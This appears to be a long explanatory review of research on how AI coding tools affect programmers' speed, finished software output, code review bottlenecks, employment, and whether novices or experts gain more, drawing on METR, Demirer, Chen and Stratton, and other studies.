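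This is a useful exercise, but TFD could extrapolate only from the tasks that developers submitted. A task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2 takes 90% less time, whereas the most successful developer in TFD's analysis saved about 25% on average. If many of the missing tasks had savings near 90%, 20% would be far too low.

### What programmers say about their own speed

Surveys don't require researchers to persuade people to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. Half of them used Claude Code regularly. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI.

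METR also asked people how much more valuable AI had made their work, wording the question three ways to check whether the answers agreed. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Even by their own estimates, AI had raised the value of their work much less than it had raised their speed.

These lower figures may still be too high. The median respondent thought, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time it was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial. The respondents were different people doing different work, so they could be right. But the developers in the trial had been just as confident that AI was helping them. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, gave lower answers than any other group.

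Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR found public examples of work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

### Why time saved overstates the gain

Someone who knows exactly how much time AI has saved her can still overestimate how much more productive she is, because AI changes which tasks people choose as well as how quickly they do them.

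Suppose a programmer works eight hours a day and normally fixes two bugs, which take four hours each. With AI, each fix takes three hours. She spends the other two hours having AI build a dashboard of the company's sales. The dashboard would have taken her 22 hours by hand, so she would never have built it without AI.

Without AI, she would have done only the two repairs that day. She now does those 1.33 times as fast, and the rest of her gain depends on what the dashboard is worth. If her employer values it as much as three hours of her old work, her day is worth 11 hours of old work instead of 8, and she is about 1.38 times as productive. All the work she did in those 8 hours would have taken 30 by hand, but she would be 3.75 times as productive only if the dashboard were worth all the hours it would have taken her to build by hand.

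In a note on this problem, METR (2026) sets out the general rule:

$$\text{gain on old tasks} \;\leq\; \text{gain in value} \;\leq\; \text{gain on new tasks}$$

The time AI saves can be measured on old tasks, which people would do without AI, or on new tasks, which they do when they have it. Measuring old tasks understates the benefit of AI because it leaves out the gain from switching to work that AI does well. Measuring new tasks overstates the benefit because it counts all the manual work avoided, including work that nobody would have thought worth doing by hand.

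METR illustrates the rule with a programmer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. AI speeds up only the pull requests. She needs both kinds of work, so METR measures the value of her day by multiplying the number of documents by the number of pull requests and taking the square root.

| Effect of AI on pull requests | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
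| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as fast | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Five times as fast | 67% | 124% | 200% |

When AI doubles the speed of work on pull requests, the three measures are fairly close, so any of them would be a reasonable guide, but at five times the speed the largest is three times the smallest. Time saved therefore becomes a worse measure of productivity as AI gets better. METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task", and expects more of them now that agents can finish some projects that would take a person days or weeks.

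The rule depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and choosing their work accordingly. The developers in METR's first trial didn't know how much AI helped them. A programmer who wrongly thinks AI is saving her time may move towards tasks where it slows her down, and then the rule can fail.

Estimates for the whole economy have the same weakness. In 2025 Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, of Anthropic, estimated that Claude could raise productivity by about 17%. They calculated that people regularly used it for tasks that made up 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high. The 80% came from requests that people had chosen to give Claude, such as translating a paragraph, and a translator's other work might not speed up nearly as much.

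### What the records of agents' work show

Researchers can also estimate the time saved from the transcripts that Claude Code keeps of each session. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model read a shortened version of each one and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the successful parts by hand. METR compared this with the time the person spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

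By this method, AI made the seven people about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the work they did with Claude Code. METR considers this a soft upper limit on how much more productive they were. Staff also estimated the manual time for 34 transcripts themselves, and their estimates were usually shorter than the AI model's.

METR also looked at eight pull requests by one employee, who said that between three and four of them wouldn't have existed without AI. Those accounted for about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken by hand. The transcripts also leave out time spent without Claude Code, such as meetings, so the gain over a whole working day is usually smaller than they suggest.

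The employee with the largest saving had at least 2.3 agents running at once on average, while the others had between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trials had developers do one task at a time, so the results may not include time saved this way. The participant with the browser project also thought he could have saved time by running several agents. If he could do his tasks again, he would give them all to separate agents, and it wouldn't matter if one got stuck because he would be reviewing the others' work.

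Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a similar method to study 41 of the main contributors to OpenAI's Codex. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that AI models estimated would take an engineer more than 24 hours to write by hand. The share was 1% in the last quarter of 2025. These estimates are also rough. Epoch had three AI models estimate the time for each pull request, and for the median one the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also treats the figures as an upper limit, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

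### How far the studies agree

Most studies find that AI helps, but positive results are less common when researchers measure its effect than when they ask people about it. Wittig and colleagues reviewed 45 papers and took 167 results from the ones that explicitly studied productivity. Of these, 63% were positive, 23% showed no effect, 10% were negative, and the rest were mixed. Among results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurements.

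Part of this difference may come from how researchers word their questions. A programmer who disagrees with the statement that AI has improved her productivity could mean that it had no effect or that it made her slower, and many surveys can't distinguish between the two.

The studies' results were most consistent on time, where nearly all showed improvements. The main exceptions were in how long pull requests waited for colleagues to review or merge them. Gains tended to be smaller on complex tasks and larger for people who had used the tools before. Developers could think they worked faster with AI and still have a low opinion of it. Five of the eight results on their opinions of the tools were negative, mostly because of wrong or invented answers.

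These are counts of results, so a small survey can count as much as a trial with thousands of people, and one paper can be counted several times. They show that AI usually helps, but not by how much. Only 12 of the 45 papers included an experiment, and many studied versions of Copilot or ChatGPT from before agents.

### Trials of newer tools

Trials take so long to run and publish that the tools have usually changed by the time the results appear. In May 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* still described the research on productivity as being about autocomplete and chatbots. That was a slight exaggeration, because METR's developers had used Cursor's agent. But programmers have gotten several better models since the results of METR's second trial came out in February.

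Even some of the newest trials use old models. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their code. The others had a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025.

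Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about how their own code worked. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent, and those who had used it before lost most of their advantage. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse on this second task.

A programmer who returns to code she never properly understood may lose some of the time an agent saved her. Her lack of understanding matters less if the agent can make the later changes too, and better agents can make more of them. But she still needs to understand the code when the agent fails or when she has to explain it to someone else.

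A much larger trial tests tools from the summer of 2026. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to work for a day with no AI, with GitHub Copilot running a small Claude model, or with Copilot offering a choice of small and large ones. The trial's August registration describes the design but includes no results.

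The design avoids the worst problem in METR's second trial, because participants can't choose their tasks. Everyone gets the same 14 tasks, adding features to a program whose code has never been online. The company took away employees' usual AI tools without warning, and employees learned which group they were in only when they logged in. Hidden tests score how much of the work each person finished in the time allowed.

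Participants get a precise specification for half the tasks. For the rest, they have to work out what to build from the transcript of an interview with a non-programmer. If AI helps much less with the interview-based tasks, as the researchers expect, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that deciding what to build is the hard part.

The trial will probably still miss some of the time that AI saves. The researchers removed any task that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt, so that people would have something left to do, but programmers would now hand those tasks over to AI completely. On the other hand, none of the participants know the code, which should make AI more useful to them than it was to METR's developers, who knew theirs extremely well.

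Another 2026 trial studied researchers rather than programmers. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes how the company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code. Over six months they started 14% more projects than a control group. The effect of using AI may have been larger, because 35% of the control group also used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those given free access.

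Yet the social scientists with Claude Code hadn't submitted or posted any more papers than the others. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so more may follow. But programmers seem to have a similar problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) finds that AI made coding more productive at 718 companies, but that only part of the gain reached the software they produced.

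## Whether more code becomes more software

Somebody has to review, test and release new code before customers can use it. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 12. If AI lets the programmers write 30, the team can still merge only 12. It writes three times as much code, but its output rises by only a fifth, and another 18 changes join the queue every week.

The step that holds up the others is called a bottleneck, or weak link. When that step is review, a large increase in code still usually leads to a little more released software, because reviewers can hurry or skim the safest changes. Economists therefore use a formula in which more of one input, such as code, always increases output, but by less and less if the other input, such as review, doesn't grow.

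### The weak-link formula

In its simplest form, the formula is

$$Y = \left(aX^r + (1-a)H^r\right)^{1/r}, \qquad r = 1 - \frac{1}{s}$$

Here $Y$ is the output of finished software, $X$ is the work that AI speeds up, such as writing code, and $H$ is human effort on the remaining steps. The weight $a$ sets how much $X$ matters at the start, and $s$ is the elasticity of substitution between $X$ and $H$.

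Let $X$ and $H$ both equal 1 before AI, so that $Y$ is also 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate that $s$ is about 0.25 in software, which makes $r$ equal to −3. With an illustrative $a$ of 0.5, suppose AI raises $X$ by 180%, to 2.8. Then

$$Y = \left(0.5 \times 2.8^{-3} + 0.5\right)^{-1/3} \approx 1.24$$

Output rises by 24%. If AI made code unlimited, the first term would vanish and $Y$ would be $0.5^{-1/3}$, or about 1.26. So the team already has nearly all the gain it can get from faster coding, and infinitely better coding tools would add only about two percentage points. The ceiling is much higher if people and AI can replace each other more easily:

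| Elasticity of substitution ($s$) | Gain in output if $X$ rises by 180% | Gain in output if $X$ is unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 700% |
| 1 | 67% | No limit |

This example has a single step after coding, but Demirer and colleagues' model has several, each of which combines the previous step's output with new human effort.

### What happened on GitHub

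Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers who work on public GitHub projects to see how far the gains from AI extend. They used confidential Microsoft data to find when developers started using GitHub Copilot, and looked for traces of other tools in the projects. For example, Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer who adds one is probably using the tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier.

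The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, by which time the initial burst of experimenting had died down.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
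| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | n/a | +30% |

Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents were added, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. But developers contributed to only 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. The combined figures add up effects measured on different people, since the autocomplete figures come from developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022. Nobody observed one group of developers raise their commits by 180% as they moved through all three generations of tools. The release figure includes nothing for autonomous agents, because they can't publish a release themselves.

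The gain in releases was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code, but close to zero for people who adopted Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. Claude Code may be better at helping people finish things, or its early users, who had to be comfortable typing commands into a terminal, may have been more skilled to begin with. The data can't separate these two explanations.

#### Fitting the model

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the autocomplete results, because autocomplete only helps with writing lines of code. Any gain further along must have passed through the human steps. If $G$ is the ratio of output with AI to output without it, their fitted model carries the gain from one stage to the next by

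$$G_{\text{next}} = \left(0.75\,G^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

Applying the formula five times leads from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and finally releases. Starting from the measured 228% rise in lines, the formula gives 30% more commits and 9% more releases, fairly close to the measured 36% and 10%.

With interactive agents, commits and releases rose more than the same formula predicts. For a 741% rise in lines of code, it predicts 32% more commits and 9% more releases, but the measured gains were 109% and 20%. These agents must also be helping with later steps, for example by summarising changes for the reviewer.

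In this model, a tool's effect on releases depends heavily on which stage of the process it improves. Unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10%. A tool that raised pull requests by 50% without helping with coding would raise releases by 18%, because only two stages remain to reduce the gain. An AI company that wanted to increase the supply of software might therefore achieve more with a small improvement to a late stage than with a huge one to an early stage.

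The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough estimate because it comes from fitting two unknowns to five data points and assumes that every stage works the same way. The model also holds human effort fixed at each stage, but a programmer who saves two hours of coding could spend them reviewing code. Demirer and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

#### How far to trust the figures

Demirer and colleagues' placebo tests roughly indicate how much of the gain comes from people adopting tools just as they get busy. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, were briefly more active but showed no lasting gain. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, still made 23% more commits months later. Docker itself may have helped, but even if the whole increase came from programmers being busier, it would explain only about a fifth of the 109% gain for interactive agents.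 Busyness could explain a larger share of the effect on releases, which is much smaller.

The 36% gain in commits with autocomplete is also within the range of results from the company experiments by Cui and colleagues, which did assign the tool at random.

AI writes verbose code, which probably makes the drop from lines to commits look steeper than it is. This verbosity has less effect on the drop from commits to releases, and commits didn't get smaller after adoption.

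A developer may also need longer than 30 weeks to turn extra code into a release. The effect on releases grew gradually after people adopted the tool, so a longer study might find a larger effect. The data cover only public projects, which leaves out most of the software that companies write for customers or for themselves.

### Whether anyone uses the extra software

A release matters little if nobody installs it, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month to 13,000. On Google Play, new apps fell for a long time to about 42,000 a month, then recovered modestly. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

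But people didn't use more new software. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat on Apple's and Google's stores and kept falling on Chrome's. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps aren't matching people with software that suits them better, since a larger share of new apps find hardly any users. This seems too strong, because the number of apps with at least a small audience may well have grown even though the share shrank. If 14% of 100,000 new apps get at least ten ratings, that is 14,000 apps, whereas 21% of 40,000 is only 8,400. An app that organises one school's bus timetable could also be very useful to the few hundred people who need it.

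Still, total use stayed flat, so the new apps are unlikely to include many big successes. Their makers may be publishing poor software because it is now so easy to make. Or the apps may be as good as ever, and the last bottleneck may be customers' limited attention. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, but under either one, a programmer who publishes twice as many apps shouldn't expect to earn twice as much.

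### Inside 718 companies

Most programmers work for companies, on code that outsiders can't see. Chen and Stratton studied this work using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. The August 2026 version of their paper covers 718 companies and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, with some 300 million events such as saved changes, completed tasks and calendar meetings.

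The researchers compared companies that adopted AI tools early with companies that adopted them later or not at all. Before adopting a tool, a company usually has to test it, get approval from its lawyers and security staff, and negotiate a contract. The time this takes varies a lot for reasons that have little to do with how fast the company is growing, so the timing of adoption is a reasonable substitute for random assignment. It is imperfect because a well-run company might both approve tools quickly and improve faster even without AI.

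AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, had small effects. Lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects, raising lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the issues that teams resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program. Teams resolve an issue once its code is running in the product. They also counted epics, larger entries that cover a whole feature or project. Neither count rose significantly after companies adopted agents, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

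That is an upper limit, so the true gain could be 5% or 10%, which would be valuable to a company that spends heavily on engineers. But it is well short of the 30% rise in code. Teams might have started putting more work into each issue, which would hide a real increase in output. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

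The count has another weakness that is harder to check, which is that a team can only resolve issues somebody has written. If product managers kept asking for the same number of features, the count could barely rise however quickly engineers worked, and it wouldn't include any small tools the engineers built for themselves. Deciding what to build would then be a bottleneck as well, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

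#### Why reviews got slower

Chen and Stratton trace the missing output to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

More code could by itself explain a longer review queue, but not the extra comments and revisions, which suggest that the code also got worse, or at least harder to approve. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that at one company, changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision.

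How a company should respond depends on the cause. If reviewers are simply short of time, it can hire more of them, but if the code is poor, it might do better to have the programmer test the agent's work properly before asking a colleague to review it.

#### What happened to employment

Chen and Stratton detected no effect on how many people the companies employed. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, counted from LinkedIn profiles. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a company could have lost one engineer in ten without the study detecting it.

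This can be true even if Copilot cut technical hiring by 29% at large firms, as Raymond and Dillon found. If a company normally hires 15 engineers a year for every 100 it employs, a 29% cut means about 4 fewer hires, which leaves the engineering staff only about 4% smaller after a year. A cut in hiring takes time to have a large effect on headcount, and most of the companies in Chen and Stratton's data had used agents for only a short time.

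*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a newer version of the paper, dated 14 November, with data that runs to August 2026 and covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers. The August estimates are therefore provisional, though Woodruff reports that the revised paper still supports his argument that developers can't read code as fast as AI produces it.

### Why the two studies give different sizes

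Interactive agents raised pull requests by 65% in Demirer and colleagues' study, while agents raised them by 23% in Chen and Stratton's. Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies define adoption. Demirer and colleagues count it from when an individual first uses a tool, whereas Chen and Stratton count it from when a company adopts one, which some employees may rarely use. If 35% of a company's engineers took up an agent and each opened 65% more pull requests, the company's total would rise by about 23%, assuming all the engineers had previously opened the same number.

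Demirer and colleagues also average individual percentage gains, which gives people who rarely commit code as much weight as busy developers. Among developers who took up interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter but by 62% in the most active. Full-time employees are probably more like the most active group.

Code review also differs between public projects and companies. The owner of a small public project can approve her own work, while an employee usually needs a colleague's permission. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests on public GitHub merge faster than people's and more often go without review, though less often than they used to. Chen and Stratton found the reverse inside companies. A solo developer may have no review queue, but she still has to decide when her program is ready to release.

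Even among public projects, the wait depends heavily on the project. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that differences between projects make up about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take, after accounting for the agent and the change itself. Projects also differ more in how quickly they deal with agents' work than in how quickly they deal with people's. The same agent could therefore help one team a great deal but mostly lengthen the queue at another.

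Simple comparisons between companies give much larger numbers. Jellyfish's *From Hype to Impact* reports that companies where all engineers use AI merge twice as many pull requests per engineer as companies where none do, and that their work moves faster. But companies that adopt AI enthusiastically may already have newer code and quicker approvals, and Jellyfish sells its software to companies that want to track such gains. Chen and Stratton got 23% from Jellyfish's data by comparing each company with its own past, which removes any advantage the company had all along.

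The two studies agree more closely on finished work than on code. Developers who took up interactive agents made 20% more releases, with a standard error of 2.6 points. If about a third of a company's engineers used agents and each gained that much, the company's releases would rise by about 7%, an increase that Chen and Stratton's data would be unlikely to distinguish from zero.

### Whether AI can take over the reviewing

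Optimists can reply that review is a bottleneck only because people do it. By late 2026 companies and open-source projects were handing much of it to AI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collected 248,641 AI-written pull requests on public GitHub that an AI had reviewed. When one company's product reviewed another's work, the first review typically arrived 1.2 minutes after the pull request opened. Such reviews were becoming more common but still reached only about 1.6% of the agents' pull requests.

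He et al. give the most detailed account of how this works inside a company. They followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of changes they merged, with no limit on what they spent on it.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
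| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Total pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and approved twice as many as before without commenting.

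The share of changes that the company later undid stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't followed by more bug fixes than usual. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the programmers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to hit the target.

This is good evidence that a company can get around the review bottleneck, at least for a while. It is weaker evidence that the company produced more useful software. He and colleagues had no records of completed features or sales, so they measured the same middle stage of the process where other studies find large gains. Undone changes are also a crude test of quality. A company can quickly undo a change that breaks the login page, but a badly organised program may not cause trouble until somebody tries to extend it a year later.

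AI also did not remove the delay entirely. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from a human's first review to approval than other changes by the same person in the same month. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes without a person, which should shorten the wait further but leaves more problems for the other safeguards to catch.

Once AI removes one bottleneck, the next one limits output. Suppose the team from the opening example could write 30 changes a week and AI could review them all, but its testers and release staff could handle only 15. Output would rise only from 12 to 15. An article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that coding never held teams up. It lists product decisions, design reviews, compliance and release procedures among the things that do. AI can help with some of these, but it won't speed up delivery at a bank that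 releases software only after a quarterly audit.

### Whether companies just need more time

When factories and offices bought computers in the 1970s and 1980s, productivity took years to rise, because companies first had to reorganise their work and train people. He and colleagues see a similar pattern at the company they studied. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when she started using AI and kept growing as she used it more. In their preferred estimate, the gain had reached 46% by April 2026.

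A survey of 734 executives about AI fits this pattern. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found productivity gains that hadn't yet shown up in the accounts, which they put down mainly to a delay before the extra revenue arrives. But executives have a motive to believe that their spending on AI will pay off, and forecasts of future revenue are easy to get wrong.

Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that companies still organise software work as they did before AI. He suggests smaller teams, which need less coordination, and moving or retraining some people for late stages such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. The weak-link formula shows how much this could help. In the earlier example, a 180% increase in AI-assisted work raised output by 24%. If the company also put 20% more human effort into the slow steps, perhaps by using time that programmers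 no longer spent typing, output would rise by 47%, nearly twice as much.

Researchers disagree about whether time alone increases the gains from AI. He et al. link the growing gains to practice, and found that AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users when new models came out. But this test was weak, because hardly anyone at the company still worked without AI by then. Demirer et al. found that people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks saw their advantage shrink and level off over the summer of 2025, despite more practice, and then rise sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November. Better models seem a more likely explanation than practice for gains in individual coding speed, though practice and reorganisation may matter more for getting the code through a company.

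Both large studies end in early 2026, and coding models have improved a great deal since. Better models could write more code and also make it need less checking, which would ease the bottleneck. If output is flat only because companies need time to adapt, finished work should pick up as they do. If the count of resolved issues is still flat after two or three years with agents, delay becomes a poor explanation.

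### What a bottleneck means for workers

A bottleneck limits how much an adopter can gain, because her employer earns money from finished software. If she writes 30% more code but the company completes only 5% more work, the company can't keep giving 30% raises to everyone who does the same. She may still impress her manager if the company counts pull requests, but the colleagues who review them get more work, and the count doesn't include whatever the delay costs the company.

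It also protects jobs. The optimists' formula for the number of programmers is $g^{\,e-1}$, where $g$ is the gain per programmer in finished software rather than code. Suppose $g$ is 1.12, the most that Chen and Stratton's results allow, instead of 1.3.

| Demand elasticity | Change in programmers if output per head rises 30% | Change if it rises 12% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −12% | −6% |
| 1.5 | +14% | +6% |

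While they last, bottlenecks therefore limit both the gains that optimists hope for and the harm that pessimists fear. They may also explain why Chen and Stratton found so little change in employment, but the estimate for engineers is so imprecise that it is hard to be sure.

The people who work at the bottleneck should become more valuable. In the earlier example, an extra hour of coding and an extra hour of review added the same amount of output before AI. Once AI raises the code written per hour by 180%, an extra hour of review adds about 2.4 times as much as before. An extra hour of coding adds only about 11% as much as before, because there is already more code than the reviewers can handle. A programmer who can do both would therefore add more by spending more of her time reviewing, while one who can only turn instructions into code has a skill that is no longer scarce at the company.

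This puts a price on the judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can't replace, but that price applies only while people do the judging. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became scarcer, as the formula predicts, and management responded mostly by using less of it. If the code proves reliable over the next few years, other companies will probably cut review too. If it doesn't, experienced reviewers will be well placed to ask for more pay.

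Programmers also learn less when colleagues approve their work without comment. Comments on pull requests are one of the main ways engineers learn why a solution will cause trouble later, and at that company the share of changes that received a comment fell by almost half.

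## Whether novices or experts gain more

Novice and expert programmers can gain very different amounts from the same AI tool. Experience becomes more valuable if experts gain more, but if novices do, AI narrows the gap in what people can do and employers have less reason to pay extra for experience. Researchers have found larger gains for novices in some cases and for experts in others, sometimes in the same occupation.

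### Where beginners gained more

The best-known evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions about software while their company introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30–34% more, while the rate for the most experienced agents changed little.

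The tool seems to work by passing on what the best agents know. It was trained on past conversations, including those of highly productive agents. A good agent may have learned over the years that a certain error message usually means the customer's licence has expired. A new colleague doesn't know this, but the tool can suggest it to her while the customer waits. The experienced agent gains little because she would have written much the same reply anyway. The tool may even get in her way. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, finds signs that AI disrupted how the top agents worked.

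So the people whose knowledge makes the tool useful gain least from it, and they also lose some of their advantage over their colleagues.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited AI, the weaker half improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. But AI made the consultants' work worse on other tasks that seemed about equally difficult.

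Consultants at one firm have similar educations, because the firm selects for that. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina to test whether AI also narrows the gap between people with very different educations. Each participant got an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria. They had to study a report with a chart and a table, then write back with the cause and a proposed solution. A randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant that already had the report.

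Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar course scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less education. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average better-educated participant would have outscored about 71% of the less educated. AI raised the scores of the better educated by 0.834 standard deviations and those of the less educated by 1.242, which shrank the gap to 0.139. The better educated kept a small lead partly because they used the assistant more effectively, for example by writing more detailed prompts.

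The less educated participants with AI also beat the better-educated ones *without* it, by about 0.69 standard deviations. Uneven adoption can therefore undo the levelling effect. If only 74% of the better-educated group and 30% of the less educated one had used AI, the rates that Lazer and colleagues found for Americans with graduate degrees and high-school diplomas, the average gap between them would have been

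$$0.548 + 0.74 \times 0.834 - 0.30 \times 1.242 \approx 0.79$$

That gap is wider than it would be without AI, even though AI helps each less educated user more. The example mixes two countries and two definitions of education, so the exact figure means little. But an experiment that gives everyone the same tool can't show whether AI is narrowing gaps in workplaces where some people don't use it.

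### Where experts gained more

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found the opposite pattern among programmers. They studied more than 30 million commits to public GitHub projects by 160,097 developers in six countries between 2019 and 2024. They tried to detect AI-written code instead of asking developers whether they used AI.

The researchers first trained a classifier to tell human code from AI code. Their human examples were mostly functions (small self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before AI could write good ones. To make matching AI versions, they used one AI model to describe each human function in English and a second to write a new function from the description. The AI versions therefore did roughly the same job as the originals but didn't copy their style. Given one human function and one AI function, the classifier would rate the AI one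 as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of new functions in the United States, 23–24% in France and Germany, and 20% in India. The shares in China and Russia were lower. Among American developers, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, while the most experienced used it for 27%.

Daniotti and colleagues then compared each American developer's output in different quarters, after removing changes that affected everyone. Moving from no AI use to the American average of 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. Senior developers accounted for all of this increase, with a gain of 6.2%. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no statistically significant gain. Seniors were also the ones who began combining software libraries in new ways, which suggests that AI helped them move into unfamiliar kinds of programming.

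The researchers suspect, plausibly, that seniors are quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes, but they didn't test this. They also counted commits without measuring their quality, so they would have missed beginners who wrote better code but no more of it. Many people contribute to public projects in their spare time, so a beginner who finishes early may stop for the evening, whereas an employee would have to start on something else. The classifier's errors also make the estimated gains too small, though it isn't clear that this would affect beginners more than seniors.

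These results conflict with the autocomplete trials at three companies, in which juniors gained more than seniors. Those trials assigned the tool at random, so they are better evidence of cause and effect for employees. Neither these results nor the trials cover today's coding agents.

Roldán-Monés (2026), in *When GenAI Increases Inequality*, also found that high-ability students benefited significantly more from AI than others. He randomly assigned university students AI support while they prepared for a series of one-on-one debates. In the working-paper version, he suggests that the high-ability students were better at getting useful information out of the AI and at using it.

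Cruces and colleagues also cite a field experiment in Kenya by Otis and colleagues, who gave small-business owners an AI adviser. The adviser had no significant effect on revenue and profits overall, but owners who were already doing well gained and those doing badly lost.

### The patent lawyers

In a trial with patent lawyers, juniors gained more while they had AI, but only seniors had improved when they worked without it. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) covers 133 lawyers at 11 American firms. A random two-thirds had an AI writing tool for three months, and the others worked without one. Google paid for the trial, supplied the tool and employs all of Autor's co-authors.

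The lawyers drafted part of a patent for an imaginary invention after 10 days and again after 90. Those in the AI group could use the tool. Lawyers from an independent firm scored the drafts without knowing who had used AI. The AI group's drafts were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than the rest.

On day 90 everyone also had to correct an error-filled patent draft without AI. Park (2026), in a Korean summary of the paper, explains that lawyers look for words such as "essential" that needlessly narrow what a patent covers. If a patent calls a spring essential, a competitor may be able to copy the invention without the spring. An inexperienced lawyer might miss the word because the sentence is clear.

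Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* found that seniors who had spent three months with AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on this test than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average gain, but more of them scored high and more scored low.

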